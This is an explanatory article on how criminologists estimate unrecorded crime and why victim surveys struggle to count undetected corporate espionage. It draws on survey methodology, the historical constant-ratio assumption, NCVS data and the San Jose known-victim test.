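# Estimating undetected espionage with criminology's methods for hidden crime

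## What the dark figure is and how a crime drops out of view

The dark figure of crime is the number of crimes that occurred but do not appear in official records. Police statistics contain only the offences that police heard about and wrdown, which for most kinds of crime is well short of the total. Criminologists estimate much of the gap by comparing the police count with victimization surveys, which ask a sample of people or firms what crimes they suffered, whether or not they reported them. This works fairly well for burglary or assault, because victims usually know about those crimes, but much less well for espionage against companies. An intelligence service that copies a firm's research files leaves the originals in place, so the firm may never find out they were copied.

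*An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime* (Haverkamp, 2020) gives the standard definition of the dark figure: offences that were committed but never came to the attention of the police or the courts, and so never entered the statistics. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) defines it more precisely as occurrences that count as crimes by some criteria but are missing from the statistics of whatever agency supplied the data. A dark figure is therefore always relative to a particular set of records. If a firm reports an intrusion to a national cybersecurity agency but not to the police, the case is missing from the police figures but appears in the agency's. If an intelligence service observes an intrusion and classifies what it saw, a government knows about the case but no public count includes it.

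The dark rate is the dark figure as a share of all crimes that occurred. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) uses the same definition. If 1,000 burglaries take place and the police record 400, the dark figure is 600 and the dark rate is 60%.

Both quantities make sense only if there is a true total to compare the records with. Biderman and Reiss describe a long argument between "realists", who wanted data that captured as much of the actual crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organized response to it. The realist view seems hard to avoid for espionage, since a leaked secret is out whether or not any authority responds. But a realist still has to define what counts as one case. The US National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) calls attacks on computer networks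 "nondenumerable", meaning that there is no obviously correct way to count them. An intruder who enters one supplier and through it reaches forty customers has committed one offence or forty-one, depending on the counting rule.

### Economic and industrial espionage

Economic espionage is the theft of business or research information for a foreign state. Industrial espionage is the theft of business information by or for a competitor, with no state involved. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 draws a similar line, as summarized in a report to Congress by the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), then the US government's coordinating office for counterintelligence. Under the Act, economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. Industrial espionage, or theft of trade secrets, requires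 an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, which is somewhat wider than theft by a competitor.

Copying, downloading or transmitting a trade secret without permission is enough to violate either provision, so the crime can be complete while the owner still has all of the information.

The victim is badly placed to know who benefits from the crime. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive listed the reasons: unrelated intruders share the same tools, intelligence services use independent hackers as proxies, and operations run through computers in third countries. Companies also have little reason to care who benefits. At a conference that the office sponsored in November 2010, industry representatives said they saw little difference between ordinary cybercrime and collection by intelligence services, and the office found that private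 organizations concentrate on damage control and prevention. A case of economic espionage may well reach the police as hacking by persons unknown, and so appear in the crime statistics but not in any count of economic espionage.

### From the act to the record

Five things have to happen before a crime shows up in police statistics. Someone commits it, the victim notices that something is wrong, the victim recognizes a crime, the victim reports it, and the police record the report. A crime that fails at any point after the first joins the dark figure. As a formula:

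recorded cases = N × awareness rate × reporting rate × recording rate

Here N is the number of crimes that occurred. The awareness rate is the share of those crimes that the victim notices and recognizes as crimes, so it covers two steps. The reporting rate is the share of crimes known to victims that they report to the authorities, and the recording rate is the share of reported crimes that the police enter in their statistics. Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the formula holds whether or not the steps influence one another. The dark rate is 1 minus the product of the three rates.

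The recording rate is the easiest to measure, because an inspector can check whether the reports a police force received led to crime records. *How effectively do police record crime*, by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, puts it at 80.5% in 2014 and 94.8% in 2025. Most of that rise had happened by the inspections of 2021 to 2022, which found a rate of 92.4%. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* describes the change up to then as statistically significant, though its figures exclude fraud. Haverkamp notes that one German author uses "twilight figure" for crimes that the police know about but never count, while another includes them in the dark figure. The formula also includes them in the dark figure, because they are missing from the records.

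Reporting rates come from victims' own answers and vary widely by offence. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) found that police in the United States learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts, 41% of burglaries and 25% of other household thefts in 2024. These are the latest rates, as *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the number of crimes for the following year but not the share reported. Victims who stay silent may fear reprisals, think the matter trivial or private, or believe that the police would not or could not help.

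Companies may also stay silent because they fear losing standing with investors, customers and employees, a reason mentioned by the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive. The National Academies add that many firms must already report major incidents to specialized cybersecurity bodies and may see no need to tell the local police as well. Bellert and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Keeper Security in which 48% of participants said that incidents had not been reported to the authorities and 41% said that they had not been reported internally. "The victim" is therefore an ambiguous term for an organization, because a technician may know about an intrusion that the managers, and whoever fills in the questionnaire, have never heard of.

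The awareness rate for burglary is plausibly close to 100%. If so, the American reporting rate of 41% and the British recording rate of 95% imply that police record about 39% of all burglaries, for a dark rate of about 61%. This is only a rough estimate, because it mixes two countries and applies a recording rate for all crime to one offence. It does show that almost all the missing burglaries are lost at the reporting step.

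The formula leaves out cases where police learn of a crime without the victim's help, from a witness or because an officer was there. Researchers therefore also refer to a detection rate, the share of offences discovered by anyone, whether victim, authority or third party. This rate is never lower than the awareness rate and may be much higher. In espionage, a government agency or security firm sometimes discovers the intrusion first and then tells the company, which is called external notification. The company is then aware of the intrusion, so the case counts towards the awareness rate even though the company noticed nothing itself.

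### Missing goods and copied files

A householder who comes home to a broken lock and a missing television notices and recognizes the burglary in about a minute. The burglar cannot take the television without depriving the householder of it, so the theft itself leaves evidence.

Copying breaks that connection, and did so before computer networks existed. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing who worked on the B-1 bomber and the space shuttle, had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house when authorities arrested him. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive thought he could have been passing material to his handlers from 1979 to 2006. In early 2010 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for economic espionage on behalf of the Chinese aviation industry. The documents would have filled nearly four filing cabinets, and moving that much paper gives colleagues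 and guards some chance to notice. The office observed that the same data would now fit on one inexpensive CD.

The remaining signs are indirect, such as a login at an odd hour, unusual outgoing traffic or a download flagged by an audit, and somebody has to be looking to notice them. Bollhöfer and Jäger (2018) point out in *Spione in der Produktion*, a survey of German manufacturers, that smaller firms use early-warning systems much less often than large ones. They suspect that a larger share of attacks on small firms goes undetected for that reason.

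A firm can also notice that something is wrong without recognising espionage. Bollhöfer and Jäger describe irregularities that never become suspected cases because the firm does not or cannot follow them up, and incidents whose effects the victim attributes to other causes. If a rival brings out the same product sooner and at a lower price, the firm that lost its lead may well blame its own slow development. A firm that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to establish whether the intruder copied anything, so it knows about the unlawful entry but not about any espionage.

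The awareness rate also depends on when it is measured. Bellert and colleagues quote an IBM figure of 207 days for the average time a cyberattack goes undetected. That average necessarily excludes attacks that nobody ever detected, but it implies that a survey about last year's intrusions will miss some that the victims will discover next year.

### The double dark field

German criminologists call the dark figure the *Dunkelfeld*, or dark field, and some distinguish a "double dark field" within it. For spying on companies, Bollhöfer and Jäger use the ordinary dark field to mean cases that a firm knows about and deliberately keeps quiet, and the double dark field to mean cases that it never learned of or never registered as harm.

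Haverkamp defines the double dark figure differently, including acts that the people involved did not perceive as crimes, have forgotten, or do not wish to disclose to the police or to researchers. An intrusion that a firm knows about but hides from an interviewer is therefore in the double dark field under Haverkamp's definition, but in the ordinary one under Bollhöfer and Jäger's. Haverkamp also mentions that Birkel and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for acts that went completely unnoticed.

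The narrower meanings are more useful for espionage because cases that victims don't report and cases they never notice call for different remedies. Bellert and colleagues argue that companies have strategic reasons to under-report cybercrime even in confidential surveys, and that this alone makes subtracting police records from survey answers fail. Stronger guarantees of anonymity or better questions might reveal some of those cases, but no questionnaire can reveal a case that the respondent never knew about. "Unnoticed cases" is a plainer name for this second kind, provided that it also includes cases where somebody saw an irregularity but did not recognize a crime.

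### A thousand intrusions

Suppose foreign intelligence services carry out 1,000 intrusions against a country's technology firms in one year. The victims notice and recognize 100 of them (an awareness rate of 10%) and report 30 of those (a reporting rate of 30%), and the police record all 30 (a recording rate of 100%). The number of recorded intrusions is therefore 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 1.00 = 30.

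A researcher now runs a perfect victimization survey, in which every firm takes part, remembers everything and answers honestly. The survey finds 100 intrusions. Only 30 of them are in the police records, so the researcher reports a dark rate of 70%. The true dark rate is 97%, because 970 of the 1,000 intrusions are missing from the records. Comparing a survey with police records in this way is standard. The National Academies explain that the US national victim survey has largely mirrored the definitions in police statistics so that the comparison would show how much crime goes unreported.

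If 30 cases are known, an undetected share of 70% implies a dark figure of 70 cases, while a share of 97% implies 970, almost fourteen times as many.

Nothing in the researcher's data hints at the error. The survey finds N × awareness rate, and the police records contain that same number multiplied by the reporting and recording rates. When the researcher divides one by the other, N and the awareness rate both cancel, and the estimated dark rate is 1 − (reporting rate × recording rate) whatever the awareness rate may be. Very different worlds produce identical data:

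| Intrusions that occurred | Awareness rate | Survey finds | Police record | Dark rate from the comparison | True dark rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 99.7% |

The survey's figure of 100 is a floor estimate: it counts only known or suspected cases, so the true number is probably higher. We can't tell from the survey how much higher.

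Trends are no more reliable. If the firms install better monitoring and the awareness rate rises from 10% to 20%, the survey finds 200 intrusions and the police record 60. Both counts double in a year when the number of intrusions stayed at 1,000. Bellert and colleagues note that recorded crime may change because of changes in crime, detection technology, victims' willingness to report or police effort, and that researchers cannot separate these causes using the records alone.

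The 100 noticed intrusions may also differ from the other 900. Biderman and Reiss thought this mattered more than the size of the dark figure, and they wanted to know which crimes each new method of uncovering hidden crime tends to pick out. Victims presumably notice clumsy intruders more often than skilled ones, and a capable intelligence service works hard to avoid notice. A researcher who studied only the noticed cases would probably misjudge what the typical spy is like as well as how many spies there are.

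Dividing the survey's result by the awareness rate would correct the count, but victims cannot supply that rate because it depends on crimes they do not know about. The question is which methods, if any, can estimate it.

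## From court records to victim surveys, 1830s to today

Governments began to collect criminal statistics in the first half of the nineteenth century, and readers soon saw that the figures left crimes out. Without surveys to correct them, statisticians such as Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and a founder of social statistics, assumed that known crime was a roughly constant fraction of all crime. Later writers called this the "constant ratio law". According to Haverkamp, Quetelet was so influential that the dark figure came to seem irrelevant, and the assumption survived until British and American research refuted it in the mid-twentieth century.

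### The constant fraction

The assumption is convenient because it lets a researcher study trends without knowing how much crime is hidden. Let C be the crimes committed in a year, R the crimes recorded and k the fraction recorded, so that R = k × C. The change between two years is then

R₂ / R₁ = (k₂ / k₁) × (C₂ / C₁)

If k is the same in both years it cancels, and a 10% rise in recorded crime means a 10% rise in crime.

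Quetelet thought k depended on how actively the courts pursued offenders, how carefully offenders hid, how reluctant victims were to complain, and whether victims knew they had been wronged. The last two factors correspond to the reporting rate and the awareness rate. He assumed that all four change slowly, which may be reasonable for a stable country over a few years but is risky over longer periods.

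Trends in recorded crime can be misleading when the share of reported crimes that police record changes. In England and Wales, that share rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 94.8% in 2025. Suppose that 1,000 crimes occurred in each of those years and that victims reported 500 of them. Police would have recorded about 403 crimes in 2014 and 474 in 2025, a rise of 18% with no change in crime. If crime had instead fallen by 10%, to 900, with victims still reporting half, police would have recorded about 427 crimes in 2025, still 6% more than in 2014.

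For a single offence, a new rule can change k much more. In April 2025, police in England and Wales started to record violent shop theft as robbery. Recorded robbery of business property rose 67% in the year to June 2026. The journalist Nelson (2026), in *Lawless Britain*, attributed most of the rise to the new rule, and The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026) also linked the two. Anyone who assumed a constant k would have concluded that robberies of businesses had risen by two thirds. The national victim survey's estimate of robberies meanwhile fell from 65,000 to 54,000, but the survey covers crimes against individuals and households, so it cannot check the business figure directly.

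Testing Quetelet's assumption of a constant ratio between reported and unreported crime requires a second measure of crime. Criminologists surveyed residents of the German city of Bochum in 1975, 1986 and 1998 and compared reported with unreported offences each time. According to Haverkamp's summary, the ratio stayed about the same for theft, but a growing share of assaults reached the police. Part of the increase in recorded assaults therefore came from victims becoming more willing to report them. Police statistics alone could not have shown that the assumption roughly held for theft but failed for assault. Bochum is only one city, and the surveys were more than a decade apart, but one clear exception is enough to refute the assumption as a general law.

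### Criticisms of official counts

People doubted official crime figures long before victim surveys existed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics*, most European countries and some American states were collecting court and prison statistics by the end of the nineteenth century, and many critics were already calling them incomplete because of the dark figure.

Thorsten Sellin, an American criminologist, turned the complaint into a working rule in 1931. He argued that a count becomes less valuable as an index of crime with each procedural step that separates it from the crime. Suppose 1,000 burglaries occur, police record 400, prosecutors charge someone for 40 and courts convict in 30. The conviction count captures 3% of the burglaries, and it is affected by changes in how detectives, prosecutors and juries behave as well as by everything that affects the police count. Sellin therefore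 preferred crimes known to the police over arrests, and arrests over convictions. By the same rule, prosecutions are a poor index of economic espionage, because they come at the end of a long procedure and a foreign intelligence officer working from abroad may never come within reach of a court.

John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel made a more radical objection in 1963. They argued that crime rates are produced by the people who define, classify and record behaviour, and that sociologists should study the rates as evidence about those people's work. Two towns with identical conduct but different police departments would have different crime rates, and they thought sociologists should study that difference rather than remove it as an error. Their argument undermines the idea of a correction factor. If a crime rate measures recording practice, multiplying it by some number doesn't turn it into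 a measure of behaviour. A government that sets up a new unit to investigate foreign intrusions will probably count more of them the next year, whether or not intrusions have increased.

Sellin's rule implies that victims are a better source than the police, because they are closest to the crime. Biderman and Reiss had each run trial victim surveys in American cities before they wrote their 1967 paper. In it they applied the institutionalist point to surveys too, even though a survey promises the fuller count that realists want. They concluded that every crime statistic, including one from a survey, involves some institution that evaluates and processes what people report. An interviewer asks about some events and not others, the respondent decides what is worth mentioning, and a coder decides whether it amounts to burglary.

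A survey therefore gives a second incomplete count, not a true total from which the police count can be subtracted. Comparing the two counts is useful because researchers partly understand how they differ in the crimes they miss. A household survey can pick up a theft that nobody reported, but not a murder or a robbery of a shop. This is why Biderman and Reiss put the question of which crimes a new source captures ahead of how much crime it reveals.

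*Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime* (De Castelbajac, 2014) traced how the "dark figure" metaphor became popular in England in the years before the country had a national victim survey. Some of the metaphor's best-known promoters used it to argue against such surveys.

### The American survey of 1966

The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago carried out the first national victim survey in 1966 for the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, which Lyndon Johnson had set up. Interviewers visited a national sample of households and asked an adult in each whether that person or anyone else living there had been the victim of a crime in the past year. They went through the types of crime in everyday language. When somebody mentioned an incident, they asked for details, including whether anyone had told the police and, if not, why not.

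The Commission then compared the survey rates with police figures the FBI had compiled for 1965. The survey covered only households, so the Commission used police rates that excluded burglaries and thefts from organizations as far as the data allowed.

The survey rates were higher than the police rates for most offences, but by very different margins. The gap was widest for rape, followed by burglary, then serious assault and larger thefts, and then robbery. The survey rate for vehicle theft was slightly below the police rate. The sample contained too few homicides for a comparison.

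The ratio of survey crime to police crime therefore depended heavily on the offence. A single multiplier for all crime would have badly underestimated rape and badly overestimated car theft. The difference makes sense, since owners need a police report to claim on car insurance, while victims of rape may fear the consequences of telling anyone. A survey like this can measure how often victims, for such reasons, don't report a crime they know about. It can't measure how often they fail to notice one, but that hardly matters for the offences on the Commission's list.

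Other countries took up the method. The United States has run a regular national survey since the early 1970s. Haverkamp reports that findings from the American studies prompted local surveys in Stuttgart, Göttingen and Bochum in the 1970s. The survey now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales has estimates going back to 1981, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes them in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026).

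### From interviews to a national estimate

The American National Crime Victimization Survey is the largest example, and its methods are published in detail. The Census Bureau conducts the interviews and the Bureau of Justice Statistics analyses them.

This survey draws its sample from a list of addresses, called the sampling frame. The Census Bureau first selects large metropolitan areas, counties and groups of counties, then addresses within them. According to Tapp and Coen, the sample in a typical year includes about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. A household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and everyone in it aged 12 or over is due to be interviewed every six months, seven times in all.

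People missing from the sampling frame never enter the estimate. The American survey leaves out prisons, hospitals, military bases and people who are homeless, and Haverkamp notes that groups missing from such samples often face a higher risk of crime. Refusals cause a similar problem, which is worst when the people who refuse have had different experiences of crime from those who answer. In 2025, 53% of eligible American households took part, as did 78% of eligible people within them, for an overall response rate of about 41%. The British survey interviews roughly 30,000 people and had a response rate of 48% in the year to March 2026. ONS acknowledges that this is far below the historical rate, but its own review found little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

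The interview starts with a screener, a set of short questions meant to bring incidents to mind, and then collects a detailed report on each incident. Statisticians classify the offence from the details, so it does not matter if a respondent calls a burglary a "robbery". The screener is hard to word because it must put legal definitions into everyday language without changing their scope. Haverkamp quotes a 2012 German question that asked whether anyone had broken into the respondent's flat, "e.g. using a crowbar, duplicate key or breaking in through the windows", and excluded cellars, attics, garages and garden sheds. Survey methodologists advise asking all the screening questions before any follow-up, because respondents who learn that each "yes" brings more questions may start to say no.

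The Bureau of Justice Statistics measured the effect of the questionnaire in 2024, when it randomly gave about half of its sample the old version and the rest a redesigned one. Both halves represented the same country in the same year, so differences larger than sampling error must come from the questionnaire. The table shows both counts and the share of victims who said the police had learned of the crime. The old questionnaire's counts and the reporting rates come from Tapp and Coen, and the new questionnaire's counts come from Truman and Tapp.

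| Offence | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference | Reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% | 24% |
| Other household theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | +32% | 25% |
| Burglary | 8.2 | 9.7 | +18% | 41% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0% | 73% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | +41% | 75% |

Rates for rape and robbery are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, and the others are per 1,000 households.

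The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of*, observed that the new questionnaire recorded more crime and that the difference was generally greater for crimes that often go unreported. Four of the five rows of the table fit that pattern. The exception is vehicle theft, which victims report more than any other offence in the table, yet the new questionnaire recorded 41% more of it.

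The total for property crime was 97.6 per 1,000 households with the old questionnaire and 138.0 with the new one. The new total is 41% higher, partly because it includes vandalism, at 10.4 per 1,000, which the old one did not. Without vandalism, the new figure is 127.6, an increase of 31%. That is still a large effect for a change of questionnaire, and it directly changes any estimate of the dark figure. The Bureau treats the two series as not comparable.

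Each interview covers a fixed reference period, which in the American survey is the six months before the month of the interview. A short period limits memory errors, but a survey year then doesn't match a calendar year. Interviews in 2024 covered crimes from July 2023 to November 2024. Asher calculates in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* that police-recorded vehicle theft fell by nearly 20% between the calendar years 2023 and 2024, but by only 7% between the periods covered by the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Someone who compared the survey's trend with the police trend and ignored the dates could mistake the difference for a change in reporting to the police.

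When the same victims suffer repeated crimes, the number of crimes exceeds the number of victims, and a survey must choose which to report. Some victims suffer similar crimes so often that they cannot describe each one. For such a series, the American survey records details of only the latest incident and counts as many incidents as the victim reports, up to 10, because a few very high answers could otherwise distort the national rate. Series made up 1.5% of all victimizations in 2024 and 4.0% of violent ones. The survey also reports how many households suffered at least one crime. In 2024 there were 13.1 million property crimes against 9.8 million households, or about 1.3 per affected household. An estimate of espionage would face the same choice between counting intrusions and counting the firms intruded upon. The two totals could easily differ more for espionage, since an intelligence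 service may return to a valuable target many times.

Finally, the statisticians weight each interview so that the sample adds up to known population totals, and they raise the weights of groups with many refusals. They can also use weights to make up for missing months. A lapse in government funding stopped the interviews in October and November 2025, so the Bureau multiplied the base weights for the second half of the year by 1.5 to let four months of interviews stand for six. This works if the missing months resembled the others. Weighting people who answered to stand for people who refused relies on a similar assumption, and the statisticians cannot fully test either assumption with the data.

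### Working out a reporting rate

The survey asks victims whether the police learned of each crime, so a reporting rate needs no police data at all. Remrey and Tinney (2026), in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, give the newest figures for property crime. In 2024 there were 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households, and 29.8 of them reached the police:

29.8 ÷ 97.6 = 0.305

Victims or others reported 30.5% of household property crimes to the police. The survey-based multiplier is the inverse, 1 ÷ 0.305, or about 3.3. For every 100 of these crimes reported to the police, there are about 330 that victims know of and are willing to mention to an interviewer.

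Comparing the survey with the number of crimes that the police recorded gives quite a different result when national totals are used. The survey's 13.1 million property crimes and its reporting rate of 30.5% imply that about 4.0 million reached the police. But the police figure in Remrey and Tinney is 17.9 property crimes per 1,000 residents, or about 6.1 million in a population of 340 million. The police therefore seem to have recorded about two million more property crimes than people reported to them.

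Differences in whom each source covers probably explain most of the puzzle. The police figure includes crimes that a household survey leaves out, such as shoplifting and other crimes against businesses, and crimes against people who are homeless or live in institutions. Subtracting 6.1 million from 13.1 million would give 7.0 million hidden crimes, for a dark rate of 53%. The victims' answers imply 9.1 million unreported crimes, or 70% of the total, before counting any reported crimes that the police did not record. The subtraction makes the dark figure too small because crimes against shops in the police figure offset unreported crimes against households.

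Comparing police counts with survey estimates requires limiting both to the crimes and victims they share. Remrey and Tinney drop simple assault from the survey's violent crimes because the police total excludes it, but the police total still includes homicide and victims under 12, which the survey does not cover. One rate is also calculated per household and the other per resident. Police counts for England and Wales are similarly broad, covering crimes against businesses, children and society as well as households, according to ONS. The Bochum researchers calculated the ratio of reported to unreported crime once with victims' answers alone and once with police records. The results differed considerably, which Haverkamp says raised doubts about how accurately people had answered.

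The same series can also be used to test Quetelet's assumption on recent data. Between 2015 and 2024, police-recorded property crime per resident fell by 28%, while property crime in the survey fell by 12%, from 110.7 to 97.6 per 1,000 households. The reporting rate fell from 34.6% to 30.5%. Differences in coverage may explain part of the gap, but a falling reporting rate would make recorded crime fall faster than actual crime. A researcher who assumed a constant ratio would have estimated a drop in crime more than twice as large as the one in the survey.

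Reporting rates for rarer crimes are less steady. With the sample split in half, the measured rate for robbery rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the rate for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. The Bureau found both changes statistically significant, but victims' habits seem unlikely to have changed so much in one year. Small numbers of cases probably explain some of the difference.

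The survey and police records both showed crime falling in 2025, but by different amounts. Property crime fell by 19% in the survey, according to Truman and Tapp's preliminary estimate, and by 12.4% in police records, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Violent crime excluding simple assault fell by 25% in the survey and 9.3% in police records. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, advise using both sources to judge changes in crime, which seems right as long as the user keeps track of what each one covers.

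### Fraud and computer misuse

Surveys designed around burglary and assault were slow to cover crimes committed through computers. The core American survey still counts only traditional violence and theft, with vandalism now added, and covers identity theft only in occasional supplements. The FBI's property crime totals consist mainly of burglary, larceny and vehicle theft, with no separate category for crimes committed online.

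This may have distorted the picture of crime as a whole. In *The Dark Figure of Online Property Crime*, Tcherni-Buzzeo, Davis and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the fall in American property crime since the early 1990s coincided with growth in online theft and fraud, which the official counts hardly captured. They criticized criminologists for treating a fall in the crimes the system was built to count as a fall in property crime generally, though they did not claim to know the true total. This illustrates what Biderman and Reiss meant by the selective properties of a source.

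Tcherni-Buzzeo and colleagues also identified the difficulty that matters most for espionage, which is that some people whose personal details are stolen never find out. These victims "share" their identity with the criminal rather than lose it. Based on existing research on reporting, the team expected official figures to over-represent cases with high losses, because victims often don't bother to report small ones.

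England and Wales went further and added these offences to the main survey, with estimates from the year to March 2017 onwards. ONS estimates that 4.5 million of the 9.6 million incidents in the survey's headline measure for the year to March 2026 were frauds. Nearly half of the crime now counted is therefore of a type that the survey's totals left out ten years earlier. ONS still leaves domestic abuse, sexual assault and stalking out of the headline measure, and asks about them in a private part of the interview that respondents complete themselves.

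Fraud suits a victim survey fairly well because victims can see the missing money on a bank statement. Computer misuse is harder to measure this way. ONS estimated around 692,000 incidents in the year to March 2025, down 32% on the year before, and attributed the drop to a 36% fall in unauthorized access to personal information, the nearest household equivalent to copying a company's files. The fall could mean that fewer intruders got in, or that more got in without the victim noticing. Survey answers would be the same in either case, so the estimate is best read as a count of incidents that victims noticed.

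### What a multiplier needs

A survey-based multiplier estimates the total number of crimes by dividing the number of reported crimes by the reporting rate. This method is respectable for burglary, but it depends on four conditions, and espionage against companies meets only part of one.

Espionage comes closest to meeting the condition of having a sampling frame. Business registers list companies much as address files list households, so researchers can sample firms, and have done so to study computer crime and spying. But most firms own nothing that a foreign state would steal, so they would make up most of a simple random sample. Researchers can oversample likely targets if they can identify them in advance.

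A survey also needs many cases. In the earlier example, victims noticed 100 of 1,000 intrusions. If those 100 struck 100 different firms in a country with 50,000, a random sample of 2,000 firms would contain about four of them. Scaling up from four cases gives the right estimate of 100, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 256. The estimated reporting rate would be even less certain, since the multiplier would fall from 4 to 2 if two of the four victims had told the police instead of one. By comparison, the American survey's estimate of about 1 million burglaries in 2025 has a standard error of 8%, and its estimate for robberies, which are much rarer, has one of 16%.

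The categories in the survey and the records must also match. Householders and police officers mean much the same thing by a burglary. In espionage, a firm may describe an incident as a data breach while the police record it as hacking, and an intelligence agency may hold the only evidence that a foreign state was responsible. The survey's numerator and the official denominator could then cover largely different sets of cases, as they do when police figures for shoplifting are combined with a household survey.

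The remaining condition is that victims know about the crime. Burglary victims nearly always do, so criminologists could spend decades on question wording, respondents' memory and survey weights without worrying much about it. A firm that never noticed an intrusion, however, would answer "no" in good faith. Paying for a larger sample of firms or getting agencies to agree on common categories would not correct that answer.

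## Testing what victims notice and tell interviewers, 1970 to today

A victim survey alone cannot show how many crimes it misses, because interviewers cannot distinguish a victim who answers "no" from someone who suffered no crime. One way to find out is a reverse record check, in which researchers select known victims from official records, give them the ordinary questionnaire, and count how many mention the crime. The US Census Bureau ran three of these tests in 1970 and 1971, in Washington, Baltimore and San Jose, while the government was planning its national victim survey.

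### Known victims in San Jose

The San Jose test came last, and the U.S. Department of Justice published its results in 1972 as *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims*. Researchers drew 620 people from the city's police reports for 1970. For each month, they aimed for 12 victims each of burglary, larceny, robbery and assault, and six of rape. They left out businesses, victims under 16 and people who lived outside the county.

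Interviewers visited the victims in January 1971 and asked about crimes during all of 1970. Nobody told the interviewers that the names came from police files, because they might then have pressed harder for an answer they knew existed. They were also using the same forms for an ordinary survey of about 5,000 households. They interviewed 394 of the 620 victims. Of the rest, only five refused, and most had moved or could not be found.

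| Crime in the police file | Victims interviewed | Mentioned the crime | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 94 | 90% |
| Larceny | 84 | 68 | 81% |
| Robbery | 80 | 61 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| Assault | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| All five | 394 | 292 | 74% |

The overall figure of 74% is the least useful in the table because it depends on how many victims of each crime the researchers chose to sample. San Jose had several thousand burglaries in 1970 but fewer than 200 rapes. The rates for single crimes are more informative. If these rates held for all victims, a survey that found 900 burglaries would imply 1,000 actual burglaries, and one that found 480 assaults would imply 1,000 actual assaults. Assault also had the lowest rate in Washington and Baltimore.

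These rates are probably too high for crime in general. The police had recorded the crime against each person in the sample, and most of these victims had presumably talked to an officer about it, which should make the crime easier to remember and to mention again. Victims who never told the police may well be less forthcoming with an interviewer. The people the interviewers could not find may also have differed from the rest.

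When victims mentioned a crime, their accounts led to the same legal category as the police record in 84% of cases. Five crimes that police had recorded as attempted rapes were classified as assaults based on the interviews, and the researchers could not tell which version was right. Where both sources gave a loss in dollars, the victim's figure was higher in 70% of cases. The median burglary loss was $379 in the interviews and $270 in the police files, which is a reason for caution about any estimate of losses based only on victims' answers.

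### Forgetting, telescoping and concealment

If victims forget crimes over time, they should mention old ones less often than recent ones. The month-by-month counts from San Jose show some of this decline. Victims mentioned 82% of the crimes from October to December 1970, the three months before the interviews, but 67% of those from January to March. The Justice Department concluded that asking about 12 months was no worse than asking about 6 for finding out whether a crime had occurred. That seems slightly optimistic given these counts, though time made much less difference than whether the crime was a burglary or an assault.

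Dates were a bigger problem. When the crime was one month old, 67% of the victims interviewed mentioned it and put it in the right month. For crimes four or more months old, only about a third did.

Wrong dates matter because every survey asks about a fixed period. Placing an event in the wrong period is called telescoping. A respondent who dates a burglary from two Decembers ago to last January adds a crime to the wrong year, and one who pushes a recent burglary too far back removes it from the right year. Haverkamp notes that victims are especially likely to pull serious, memorable offences into the period, which inflates the count. The San Jose test could not measure this because every crime in its sample had happened in 1970. The tests in Washington and Baltimore gave better evidence on telescoping. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Surveys* (1987) lists measuring telescoping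 among the programme's aims.

The usual remedy, called bounding, is to interview the same household more than once and use the first interview as a boundary. Suppose a household tells an interviewer in July about a burglary. In January, when asked about the six months since then, it reports what sounds like the same burglary but dates it to August. The survey staff can compare the two reports and drop the second. Bounding works only for households that stay in the sample, and it doesn't recover crimes that people forgot. The planners of the national survey chose a six-month recall period partly because victims dated crimes more accurately over six months than over twelve, although the shorter period doubled the number of interviews needed for a given precision.

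Bounding would work badly for espionage, because companies often discover intrusions late. Suppose an intruder enters a firm's network in March and the firm finds out in September. At the July interview, the firm says that nothing happened. At the January interview, which covers July to December, it dates the intrusion to March, outside the period, so the survey never counts it. This happens even though the firm forgot nothing and answered honestly both times. A survey of firms would have to ask what they had discovered during the period as well as what had happened in it.

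Victims in San Jose told interviewers about 75% of violent crimes by strangers, 58% of those by people they knew and only 22% of those by relatives. The last figure comes from just 18 cases, but the same pattern appears for rape, where victims mentioned 84% of attacks by strangers and 54% of attacks by men they knew. Forgetting does not explain this pattern, because people are unlikely to forget an attack by a relative more easily than one by a stranger. Some victims were probably concealing the attack, and others may not have thought of it as a crime. The test cannot separate these two groups, because neither mentions the attack to the interviewer.

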